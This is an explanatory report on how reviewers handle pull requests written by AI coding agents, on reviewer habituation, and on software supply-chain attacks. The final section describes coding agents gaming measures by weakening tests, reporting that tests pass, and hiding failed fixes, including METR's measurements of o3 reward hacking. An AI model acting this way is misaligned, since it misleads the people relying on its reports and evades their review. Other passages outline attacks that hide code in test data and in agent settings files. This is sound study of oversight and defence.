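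The share of merged pull requests that mixed application code with infrastructure also varied by agent. In AIDev, it was 15% for Copilot and 2% for Codex. The dataset was missing file lists for almost all of Claude Code's pull requests, so its figures are weak evidence about that agent.

In Soualhi and Suleiman's matched pairs, 43% of the mixed pull requests in AIDev and 56% in MOSAIC-3M were silent merges, meaning they were merged without anyone else's visible involvement. Half of these merges took about 30 minutes or less.

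A much larger share of the agents' work, between 18% and 25% of their merged pull requests, changed only documentation, tests or lockfiles, which reviewers tend to read lightly. Much of this was harmless, since the file they changed most often was the README, a project's introductory page. But the group also includes tests and lockfiles, and the study doesn't report their review rates separately. These figures come from months when, according to Agarwal and colleagues, projects were merging over half of agents' changes without human review, so the rates of silent merging may have fallen since.

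## Do reviewers check less as they see more agent-written changes?

By early 2026, projects were merging a much smaller share of agents' changes without human review, which left people with more of them to check. The number of changes was also growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Lines merged per engineer there were flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose in 2025 and rose faster in 2026.

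Other companies describe similar growth. *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026) reports that the average engineer at Imprint merges four times as many pull requests as two years earlier. Imprint's incidents fell by 42% from one half-year to the next, so more merges don't have to mean more failures, though these are the company's own figures. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the newsletter Confident Commit, uses data from the CI company CircleCI to count automated runs on work that teams haven't merged yet. The number active on a typical day rose 40% after the first quarter of 2026, but most teams weren't delivering any faster.

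Volume could weaken review in two ways. A reviewer who has twice as many pull requests and no more time has to spend less time on each. The reviewer might also become habituated, reading less carefully even on a quiet day after approving 40 agent-written pull requests and finding nothing seriously wrong. Assigning fewer pull requests would ease the workload but might not reverse the habituation.

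### Approvals rise and comments fall

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation in AIDev. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Together, these reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. A GitHub review can approve a change, request changes or only comment. The approval rate is the share of reviews that approved.

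The researchers compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth. The approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews requesting changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

The rise looks smaller when comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews, where approval went from 30.1% to 36.8%, because the halves include all the reviews in between. Both results describe the same gradual trend, but individual reviewers varied: 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change.

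The median time from the opening of a pull request to a review also grew, from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think this was because agents' pull requests waited longer in the queue, not because people spent longer reading them.

They checked three other explanations for the rise in approvals:

- **Date.** Something else might have changed during 2025. For each of 343 reviewers, the researchers fitted a model that predicted approval from both the reviewer's experience and the date. More experience went with more approval for 65% of them, while a later date did so for only 46%. But experience and date increase together for anyone who keeps reviewing, and half of the 400 reviewers had about 17 reviews or fewer, so the model can't separate the two very well.
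- **Size.** Later pull requests might have been easier to review. Their median size stayed about the same, although a change can become simpler without becoming shorter.
- **General leniency.** Reviewers might have become more approving of everyone. In January 2025, they approved agents' changes less often than people's in the same projects (30.7% compared with 37.8%). By June the approval rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' changes.

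The comparison with people's changes is the most informative of these checks, because a heavier workload alone would probably have affected reviews of both kinds of change. But only 26 reviewers reviewed enough agents' changes in both periods to be compared individually, so the monthly rates partly reflect who happened to be reviewing. The human-written sample also appears to be the one Singla and colleagues used, which probably includes some changes by bots or AI agents.

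### Had the agents earned more trust?

Reviewers may have been right to approve more. All four main agents in the data received updates during 2025, and developers may have learned which tasks to give them. Even if the code didn't improve, reviewers who were too cautious at first could have learned to stop holding up sound changes.

Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review than before, while those whose rate was stable wrote about as many. Yu and colleagues argue that justified trust would have led people to approve more while inspecting just as closely. But the drop in comments is weak evidence of less inspection, because better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments.

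Results for the individual agents don't settle the question either. Among people who reviewed more than one agent's work, approval rose by 9 to 10 points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, not just one agent's code. But the same pattern could appear if all the agents improved during the same months. Across all 400 reviewers, the increase was statistically clear only for Copilot.

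Data on later defects would help. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up that uses the same reviews, call defect rates after merging the cleanest test, but AIDev doesn't include them. The main explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Faulty share of agents' changes | Share of faults reviewers catch | Faults merged per 100 changes submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
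| Agents improved | Falls | Stays the same | Falls |
| Reviewers stopped holding up sound changes | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Habituation | Stays the same | Falls | Rises |

Counting defects after merging might not be enough to detect habituation, because an agent can improve while its reviewers check less. Suppose 20 of an agent's first 100 changes are faulty and reviewers catch ten of them. A few months later, only eight of 100 are faulty, but reviewers catch just two. The number of faulty changes merged has fallen from ten to six, even though reviewers now catch a quarter of the faulty changes instead of half.

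Researchers would also need to know how many bugs reviewers caught. They could give the same changes, some with planted bugs, to people who have reviewed many agent-written changes and people who have reviewed few. Experience would not be randomly assigned, so it would be better to randomly choose some reviewers to review a long run of sound agent-written changes first, and then check whether they miss more planted bugs than the others.

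### What the wording of comments didn't show

Reviewers who pay less attention might write vaguer or more repetitive comments. The follow-up tested for this in 10,104 inline comments by the same group of reviewers, using four measures: the variety of words, how predictable the wording was, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked a question or proposed an action. None showed a significant decline with experience. Average comment length also barely changed, from 17.6 words at the start to 17.5 at the end.

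Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments were about as specific as before. This is evidence against a general decline into careless reviewing. It is weaker evidence about approvals without comments, which have no text to measure. Half of the comments were also 11 words or shorter, so there was little text from which to measure specificity.

Yu and colleagues then compared comments using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would predict, but the direction of the change varied between reviewers. The researchers suggest monitoring this drift as a sign of habituation. That seems premature, because a reviewer's comments would also change if they moved from the login page to the payment system.

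The best model for telling early comments from late ones did only slightly better than always guessing "late" (0.74 versus 0.71, where 1 is perfect). Approval tended to change before the specificity of comments did, so the language of the comments didn't give an early warning. The follow-up confirms that approval rose, but it is not an independent replication because it covers the same 400 people and shares two of its three authors with the first study.

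### Slower review in companies

Evidence from companies seems to point the other way. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the economists Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from Jellyfish, a platform that companies use to track their engineering teams' work. Because firms adopted coding agents at different times, Chen and Stratton compared changes in firms that had adopted them with changes in firms that had not yet. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the agents.

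The November version of the paper uses more recent data and a different sample from the August version. The November results in the table come from a summary in Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. A German podcast episode, Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), gives the same numbers of firms and developers.

| After a firm adopted coding agents | August version (718 firms, data to March 2026) | November version (655 firms, data to August 2026) |
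|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Up 30% | Up 44% |
| Pull requests | Up 23% | Up 35.7% |
| Completed tasks | No significant change | Up 13.7%, borderline significance |
| Time to approval | Longer | Up 56.1% |
| Comments per change | More | Up 38.6% |

The August version also reports that a larger share of code updates needed revisions, though its abstract doesn't give the size of the increase. Firms produced much more code but finished only slightly more work, so Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck.

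In the November version, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff, a software developer and writer, had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to extra code by rubber-stamping it. After reading the paper, Woodruff withdrew that claim and described review as a safeguard working under a heavy load.

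That is a reasonable reading of the comments and revisions. Longer pull requests don't seem to explain the extra comments, since lines rose 44% and pull requests rose 35.7%, so the average pull request grew by only about 6%. But the longer review times are weaker evidence of careful reading. Chen and Stratton also estimate that the labour that firms devoted to review rose 43.4%. If this refers to working time, it increased by only about 6% per pull request, far less than the 58.5% rise in review times.

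Woodruff adds that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure outages. The evidence from public repositories is less encouraging. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests and found that 62% of approvals contained no words. In the same repositories, that share had risen by 8.5 percentage points since 2022, after changing little before then. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, like Chloe's. Reviewsaur also has an interest in finding that reviewers don't read, because it sells a tool that quizzes them on each change.

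Firms have a strong incentive to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it accelerates as much as coding. Woodruff worries that managers will make review look faster by setting targets for merge times or approving more changes automatically, even though smaller changes and better tests could make it faster with someone still reading the code.

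### How firms can request more changes while reviewers approve more

The two sets of results are compatible, partly because they answer different questions. Chen and Stratton compared a firm's review of all its code, whoever wrote it, before and after the firm adopted agents. Yu and colleagues had no "before" period and measured how each person's reviews of agent-written code changed after that person started reviewing it.

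A hypothetical company receives 100 pull requests a month, all written by people, and its reviewers send back ten for changes. After it adopts agents, it receives 60 from people and 60 from agents. Reviewers are wary of the agents' work and send back 18 of the agents' pull requests and six of the people's, for an overall rate of 20%. A few months later they have relaxed and send back only 12 of the agents' and still six of the people's. The overall rate has fallen to 15%, but it is still above the original 10%. Researchers could therefore find stricter review by comparing the company before and after adoption, or growing leniency by following its reviewers in the months after adoption.

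Staffing could have a similar effect. If a company keeps assigning more people to review, those new to agents' code may be strict at first, which would keep the company's average level of scrutiny high even as each person relaxes. Chen and Stratton's finding that firms shifted labour from coding to review makes this plausible.

The settings also differ. Yu and colleagues studied public projects in the first seven months of 2025, and Chen and Stratton studied companies up to August 2026. Company reviewers may have stayed careful throughout, or they may have begun to check less carefully, a change that an average over the whole period after adoption would hide. Finding out would require following individual reviewers at similar companies.

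### What evidence reviewers want

Reviewers say they are harder on AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests they believed were mainly AI-written. Respondents answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61% said they needed more evidence before approving them.

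Reviewers also wanted different evidence before approving AI-written changes. For human-written changes, the most common reason to feel ready to approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41%). For AI-written changes, only 24% chose that answer, and 55% said they had to be able to reason through the critical cases themselves, compared with 29% for human-written changes. More reviewers ran or inspected the tests when a change was AI-written (65% compared with 52%), but fewer accepted tests as enough. This makes sense if the same agent wrote both the code and its tests, since a mistaken assumption could appear in both.

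When one part of a change remained uncertain, 44% of respondents would block an AI-written change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Respondents also wanted a person to answer for the code. Unclear ownership was a reason to stop reviewing an AI-written change for 29% and a human-written change for 15%. About a third wanted a statement from someone who could explain and maintain the change, and a similar share wanted to know which parts were generated and which a person had edited. When judging how far to trust an AI-written change, 58% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and 32% considered the tool's reputation.

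This stated caution hardly fades with experience. People who had reviewed more AI-written changes reported a slightly smaller gap in trust, but the correlation was only −0.13, and other tests found no significant link. This is hard to reconcile with the rising approval rates in AIDev, especially since some respondents were recruited from reviewers in that dataset. Reviewers may not notice their own habituation, just as most participants in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment denied that a file's position had affected them. They may also have become more cautious since mid-2025. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because each person answered only once, and it relied on self-reports rather than observed behaviour.

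### Who bears the cost of checking

A second paper on the same survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), examines how the extra work is shared. About 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. AI reviewers may not have helped. Developers who used them found it no easier to keep up, according to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026).

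An author can now produce a change in minutes without understanding it, which leaves the reviewer to work out what it is for, whether it fits the project and whether its tests check anything important. Of 128 informative answers about this imbalance, 43% described strain or frustration at being handed such work. One respondent gave the example of a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Rahman, Alam and colleagues call the missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to make up for what the author left out.

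Many reviewers try to shift the effort back to contributors. Two-thirds require an AI-written pull request to pass its tests before they will review it, and 57% require a clear description. About 65% put off or skip AI-written pull requests with a vague, generic description, and half do so when a change alters the program's behaviour without adding tests. These rules protect reviewers' time, but they can delay useful work from newcomers who don't yet know what a project expects.

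Reviewers apply this caution unevenly. The survey asked how likely people were to accept a change without further explanation if its automated checks had passed.

| Likely or very likely to accept | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Added tests | 80% | 62% |
| Refactoring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52% | 20% |
| Performance changes | 23% | 12% |
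| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The differences may be exaggerated because the question about AI-written changes always came second and was specifically about explanation from a human. Even so, most respondents would accept AI-written tests based on a passing run. The survey didn't cover lockfiles or workflow files.

Some reviewers have started checking more. Of 200 informative answers about what people had started or stopped doing, 62.5% described more active checking, such as running the code themselves. One person wrote, "I stopped glancing over boilerplate and test additions", explaining that AI-written tests can raise coverage while missing important cases.

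Others now write less. In answers about how they communicate, 28% described a shift from teaching towards brisker, more transactional comments, and a few respondents said they no longer write long explanations for what looks like unedited AI output. This could also explain the fall in comments that Yu and colleagues found, since a reviewer may read an agent's code as carefully as before but see no point in trying to teach the agent.

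## Have attackers used thinly reviewed parts of the software supply chain?

Many reviewers would accept tests and routine changes just because the test run passes, which could let an attacker hide harmful code in them. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on or the tools that build it, so one bad change to a popular package can affect thousands of other projects.

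In the 2024 attack on xz Utils, the attacker hid code in files that people rarely read. In most of the later incidents, attackers stole credentials and published malicious releases without anyone's approval. Careful review by the publisher would have made little difference in those cases, but the projects that installed the releases could still have checked them.

### xz Utils: code hidden in test data

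xz Utils is a set of compression tools used in many Linux systems, which Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed for a new maintainer. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add changes to the project directly, and in March 2023 began making its releases.

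In February 2024, Jia Tan added malicious code to a compression library, disguised as binary test data. Testing such a library requires odd and damaged files, and a note in the test folder already explained that many of them were handmade. According to the timeline, Jia Tan took advantage of this to add files that "wouldn't be carefully reviewed".

The data was harmless until an altered build file activated it. Jia Tan put that file only in the release archive, the bundle of source code that Linux distributions download. Collin confirms that the altered file was never in the project's Git repository. Someone who read every change there would have seen opaque test files, but not the code that made them dangerous. The extra file in the archive wasn't suspicious in itself, because release archives often contain build files that the repository doesn't. Imtiaz and Williams found similar differences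 between published packages and their repositories.

Jia Tan could take the most important steps, adding the test data and publishing the archive, without anyone's approval. A change made that same month contained a small typo that disabled a security feature in the xz command, and review may have failed to catch it. The record lists Collin as the committer, and according to the timeline, it is more likely that Collin missed the typo than that Jia Tan forged the name.

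Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes finding the xz backdoor not through code review but while investigating errors from a memory-checking tool and remote logins that took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund warned the public almost five weeks after the first malicious release. By then the code had reached few Linux distributions, and mostly their pre-release versions.

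CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised users to downgrade to an unaffected version of XZ Utils, such as 5.4.6, in its alert *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024). Debian restored older code and rebuilt its build machines, and Arch Linux started building xz from the repository instead of the release archive. Collin removed Jia Tan's access, reviewed the project's past commits, and published clean releases in May 2024. The review notes are on the project's website, Tukaani.

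Two CISA officials argued, in a statement reported by Cybersecurity Dive, that companies that use open-source software should contribute money or developer time so that security doesn't depend on one maintainer. The attacker succeeded by becoming the project's second maintainer, though a trusted person already in that role might have made the attack harder.

### tj-actions/changed-files: an automatically merged pull request

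In March 2025, an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub Action that lists the files changed in a pull request. The alteration made workflows that used the Action write their passwords and keys into their logs. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

The attacker had a stolen token (a credential that lets a program act as a user) with permission to change the repository. They disguised a malicious commit as one from the update bot Renovate and added it to a genuine Renovate pull request, which the project merged automatically. They also redirected the Action's version labels to the malicious commit, so projects using an old version received the malicious code. This affected versions 1 to 45.0.7 on 14 and 15 March, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066*.

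The pull request in the tj-actions attack was probably just camouflage, although the attack looks like a clear case of exploiting trust in update bots. The attacker's token also let them redirect the labels, which needed no pull request. That token came from an earlier compromise of another Action, reviewdog/action-setup, and Unit 42 found no pull request in that attack. ITPro's *Hackers are spoofing themselves as GitHub's Dependabot to steal user passwords* describes another campaign that exploited trust in update bots, using fake Dependabot changes against hundreds of repositories.

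Loose access control may have mattered more than loose review. The reviewdog project automatically invited past contributors to join and gave them permission to change its repositories. Its maintainer later agreed that the attacker could have gained access this way.

Projects that used the Action had even less opportunity to review the change. If Ana's workflow file had referred to the Action by version label, the malicious code would have run without any new line for Chloe to read. Referring to one exact commit would have prevented this, unless someone updated the reference to the malicious commit.

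The security company StepSecurity detected the attack on 14 March. Unit 42 concluded that the attacker had first targeted a project owned by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, but failed to use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages. The 23,000 repositories were at risk, but not all of them necessarily leaked anything. Version 46.0.1 fixed the flaw, according to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025). CISA also added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

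### Shai-Hulud: publishing under stolen identities

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. It collected developers' credentials from infected machines, used them to log in to npm as their owners, and published infected versions of those developers' packages. The security company Socket disclosed it on 15 September 2025, according to CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). The worm infected more than 500 packages, including some published by the security company CrowdStrike.

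The worm published directly to the npm registry, bypassing the projects' code review. A package could have had a malicious release even if two people had carefully reviewed every change on GitHub.

Most of the advice in CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) concerned credentials and the projects that had installed the compromised packages. CISA told organisations to replace developers' credentials, require phishing-resistant login methods, and search their lockfiles for affected packages. It also recommended keeping npm dependencies on known safe releases from before 16 September.

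In August 2026, a descendant of the worm appeared and began to spread in a different way. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), a StepSecurity analysis, traces it to the stolen GitHub account of a developer who maintained keyv, cacheable and related data-storage packages. The attacker pushed changes directly to the main branches of three repositories, and the projects' own release workflows then published 11 malicious packages.

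Those packages came with valid provenance, a signed record of the commit and workflow that produced a release, so an automated check for valid provenance would have accepted them. Provenance can't show that the maintainer authorised the commit.

The attacker seems to have expected someone to look at the changes. They added a test that made the malicious addition seem intentional, and surrounded it with routine-looking configuration commits. No one had to approve the changes, so this disguise could only have delayed discovery.

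StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the releases within minutes. The first public alarm on GitHub came at 10:17 UTC on 4 August, 42 minutes after the malicious version of keyv appeared, and npm began removing packages at 10:39. By then the worm had collected credentials from other victims and was publishing under their names.

Published counts differ, partly because some are of packages and others of versions.

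| Source | Count for August 2026 |
|---|---|
| StepSecurity (Likhith) | 444 packages, 2,212 versions |
| Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm package hijacked in supply chain attack* (2026) | More than 400 packages |
| Integrity360 | 452 packages, 2,251 versions |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) | More than 1,300 versions |
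| TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* | More than 1,300 packages |

StepSecurity's count is the best primary figure because it comes from the company's own monitoring and a list of every affected version it identified. The count covers less than four hours, and Likhith warns that it is probably incomplete. The figure of 1,300 packages probably came from confusing versions with packages.

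None of these figures counts infected machines. Developers download keyv about 154 million times a week, but npm restored the previous version after about 100 minutes, and many projects would not have requested a new version in that time.

Defenders have since made malicious packages easier to spot. In 2026, Dependabot began alerting projects to known malware in their npm dependencies. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes how GitHub extended its malware advisories to eight package ecosystems.

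### AsyncAPI and Ethersphere: attacks through release automation

AsyncAPI makes tools for describing how programs exchange messages. On 14 July 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of four of its npm packages, which together had over 3 million downloads a week, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised Asyncapi Npm Packages* (2026). Datadog believes the attacker obtained the release bot's credentials through an already public weakness in the project's CI.

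The project had known about the problem for months. Microsoft (2026) reports that someone had tested the weakness on 29 April, and that a change proposed on 17 May would have prevented code submitted by outsiders from accessing the project's secrets. The proposal was still under review when the attack happened eight weeks later. Microsoft's evidence shows that the vulnerable workflow processed the attacker's change before the malicious releases, but it doesn't show how the attacker obtained the credentials.

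If Datadog is right, slow review contributed to the harm. Someone had already examined the workflow and found the weakness, but the fix was still in the review queue. The review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton describe can harm security in this way, though nobody can be sure that the fix would have stopped this attacker.

The Ethersphere attack on 9 November 2026 also used release automation. Ethersphere makes tools for Swarm, a decentralised storage network. One of Ethersphere's maintainers wrote that the attacker had used stolen CI credentials. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes one malicious release each of the JavaScript library bee-js and the Swarm Desktop application. Both could steal the key to a user's cryptocurrency wallet.

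The malicious bee-js release was the latest version on npm for about 75 minutes. Socket, which analysed the incident, estimates that this release was downloaded about ten times. The Swarm Desktop release was available for about eight and a half hours and was downloaded at least 65 times. Both figures include downloads by researchers or automated scanners, and The Hacker News had found no reports of stolen funds.

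Two of Ethersphere's packages and the source code for Swarm Desktop allowed a range of bee-js versions that included the malicious one, so anyone who did a fresh install during those 75 minutes could have received it without editing a manifest. A lockfile that recorded the earlier version would normally have prevented this.

The maintainers withdrew the malicious application and released a clean one, signed with a new certificate. In its advisory on bee-js, GitHub told users to treat any computer with the malicious release as fully compromised. Removing the package would not protect a key that had already been stolen.

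Publishers can shorten such attacks by monitoring their own releases. In July 2026, an attacker used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions of the jscrambler package. According to Fortuna's *Security Incident Postmortem*, the package's maintainers noticed within seconds. They published a clean release the same day.

### Was thin review the cause?

One test is whether a careful, independent reviewer working within each project's normal process would probably have stopped the malicious release.

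| Incident | What happened to the publisher's review | Would careful reading have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| xz Utils | Absent for the test data and the release archive | Possibly, if someone had also compared the archive with the repository |
| tj-actions/changed-files | Absent for the automatically merged pull request | Probably not, because the stolen token also allowed changes without a pull request |
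| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Never reached | No |
| Shai-Hulud, 2026 | Bypassed by direct pushes, and later by publishing straight to npm | Not without a rule that made approval compulsory |
| AsyncAPI | A fix for the suspected weakness was awaiting review | Possibly, if the project had merged the fix sooner |
| Ethersphere | Bypassed with stolen CI credentials | Probably not |

Thin review plausibly contributed to the xz attack, because the attacker chose files that were hard to inspect. It does not explain most of the other attacks, in which the attacker didn't need a reviewer's approval.

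Requiring a second approval could still have helped in some of these cases, even if the second person had barely read the code. If nobody could merge or publish alone, an attacker with one stolen account would have needed to steal a second account or trick the owner of a second account. In the keyv attack, this might have interrupted the first wave. But the rule would have to cover releases and workflow files as well as source code, and the stolen account would have to lack permission to turn it off. Projects with one maintainer would also struggle to adopt it.

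The known incidents may understate how often attackers get past reviewers. A worm that publishes hundreds of packages in an afternoon attracts attention, but a small harmful change that a reviewer approved could go unnoticed for years, or look like an honest mistake when found. The xz attack came to light partly because its code slowed logins. The known incidents therefore show that stolen credentials are an important route, but not that attacks through poor review are rare.

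When a publisher's review fails to stop a malicious release, projects that use the package can still check it themselves. This would have been fairly easy for keyv, since Likhith compared the malicious version with the previous one and found only two added files and a changed manifest. Someone who made that comparison before installing would have had good reason to stop, but many projects leave such updates to a bot.

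### How bots spread a malicious release

On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to send web requests. Google's threat intelligence team concluded that the attacker had gained access by deceiving the maintainer, and reported that npm removed the versions within three hours.

GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* traces what happened in public GitHub repositories during that time. Dependabot made the first update to the malicious version five minutes after that version was published.

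| Updates to a malicious axios version | Number |
|---|---|
| Public repositories that updated | At least 895 |
| Still available for analysis | 527 |
| Change pushed directly to a branch | 313 |
| Change made through a pull request | 214 |
| Pull requests opened by a bot | 154, including 111 by Dependabot and 30 by Renovate |
| Bots' pull requests merged into the main branch | 95 |
| Merged by a bot without human involvement | 50 |

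Automatic merging has put a malicious release into projects, including the application generator JHipster. Dependabot opened the JHipster pull request 40 minutes after the release appeared, and auto-merge accepted it 16 minutes later.

GitGuardian's numbers don't fully support its conclusion that repositories took in the update "without a single human approval". If bots merged 50 of the 95 pull requests, people presumably merged the other 45. Those people may have read only the version number and the test result, which would fit what developers told He and colleagues about Dependabot.

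These counts can't show how much more likely a project was to install the malicious release if it used a bot. Working that out would require knowing how many projects using axios had a bot, how many didn't, and how many in each group updated. GitGuardian could examine only public repositories that were still available, and owners may have deleted some of the affected ones. The 313 direct pushes had no pull request, but the breakdown doesn't show whether people, bots or coding agents made them.

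The timing of each bot's check mattered too. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that 56.2% of the update schedules in Dependabot settings were daily. If daily checks were spread evenly over 24 hours, about one in eight would fall within a given three-hour period. So many projects may have avoided the malicious release only because their bots didn't check while it was available. Dependabot's waiting period should now make updates this soon after a release less common.

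Closing a pull request that adds a malicious dependency may not prevent all the harm. CI often installs the dependency to run the tests, so the malicious code can run before anyone reviews the change. What it can steal depends on which credentials the project gives that workflow. Careful review before merging would still protect the product and the developers who install it later.

Bots can also undo a protection that a project has chosen. In March 2026, attackers compromised trivy-action, a GitHub Action that runs a security scanner. GitGuardian found a few cases where a project had pinned the Action to an exact commit and the Renovate bot replaced that commit with the malicious one. In most of these cases, the change to the workflow file also triggered the workflow. GitGuardian now recommends that projects stop Renovate from changing a pinned commit when the version number stays the same.

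A daily.dev summary of another GitGuardian analysis of trivy-action reports that 474 of 30,353 sampled repositories, or about 1.6%, ran the malicious code on 19 or 20 March. The summary doesn't separate repositories that a bot had updated from those that were already using a version label the attacker controlled.

### Coding agents as installers and targets

There is much less evidence that coding agents install malicious releases. GitGuardian describes one case, from the attack on LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting programs to AI models. An agent updated the lockfile of an experimental machine-learning project, which downloaded and ran the malicious version. The company's security monitoring didn't cover the project, but someone later noticed an unusual load on the machine.

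There seems to be no published estimate of how often this happens. Pull requests leave a public record, but an agent can install a package on a developer's computer and delete the project an hour later. GitGuardian also points out that an agent may use a different package manager from the one the team has secured. A waiting period set only in uv, for example, would not apply if the agent used pip.

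Warnings about attackers targeting coding agents are more common. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524*, an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malware, describes how the August 2026 worm changed project settings so that its code would run when a developer or coding agent opened a copy of the repository. Likhith identifies Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and the editor VS Code as targets. A month later, The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reported that the worm was searching 469 places for credentials, including the settings of AI tools.

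Google's investigators saw one criminal group try to move from compromised AI software into the rest of a victim's network. Amazon has warned more generally that attackers are beginning to probe AI-based code systems (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*).

The settings files for editors and coding agents may be another low-scrutiny zone. They look like personal preferences, but some can start programs, so a careless approval could have the same consequences as an unread change to a build script. In the keyv repository, the attacker added such settings in a commit labelled as a routine configuration update. Nobody had to approve that commit, so the incident doesn't show whether a reviewer would have noticed the settings.

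## Could a coding agent exploit weak review itself?

Even without an attacker, a coding agent could put a harmful change in a file that nobody reads. The agent might have made a mistake, changed the file to get a better test result, or hidden something from its operator, and a reviewer might see the same diff in each case.

### Telling mistakes, gaming and concealment apart

Suppose Ana asks a coding agent to fix the blurred photographs. The agent changes the resizing code and adds a test that checks only whether the code produces a photograph. The test passes, and Ben glances at it and approves the pull request, but the photographs are still blurred. The weak test has at least three possible explanations.

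| Explanation | What the agent did | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Wrote a weak test without noticing the problem | Nothing in the agent's log suggests it had detected the blur; similar mistakes turn up in files that people read closely |
| Gaming a measure | Wrote a better test, saw the code fail it, and weakened the test | The log shows the failure before the edit; the behaviour becomes rarer when the agent can't change the tests |
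| Deliberate concealment | Found that the fix had failed and hid this from Ana | The agent's report contradicts its log; it removes evidence; it behaves differently when it expects someone to check |

Gaming and concealment can overlap. An agent that weakens a test and then reports that all tests pass has both gamed the measure and misled Ana, even though the report is literally true.

The location of mistakes in merged code is weak evidence of an agent's intent. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in source files and 20 in tests, and reviewers catch 12 in the source files but only four in the tests. The merged code then has twice as many mistakes in tests as in source files, even though the agent made equal numbers in each. To learn whether agents put more mistakes in files that reviewers skip, researchers would have to examine the code as the agents submitted it, before any review.

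### How often agents game tests

Developers often judge agents by whether their code passes tests, and agents can often edit those tests. Reviewers tend to read tests lightly, so an agent that edits one to improve its score can end up working in a low-scrutiny zone without having sought out weak review.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published early measurements of "reward hacking", or gaming a measure, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 model did this in 0.7% of runs across one large set of software tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. METR suggests that gaming was more common in the second set because the model could see exactly how the tasks were scored. METR may have undercounted, because its two detection methods each missed cases that the other found.

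o3's answers suggested that it could recognise the behaviour as unwanted. After it had produced one such plan, METR asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made no difference on one task, where it planned to game the scoring in 80% of 20 runs with or without that instruction. But o3 also described its shortcuts openly in its output, so most of this behaviour fits gaming better than concealment.

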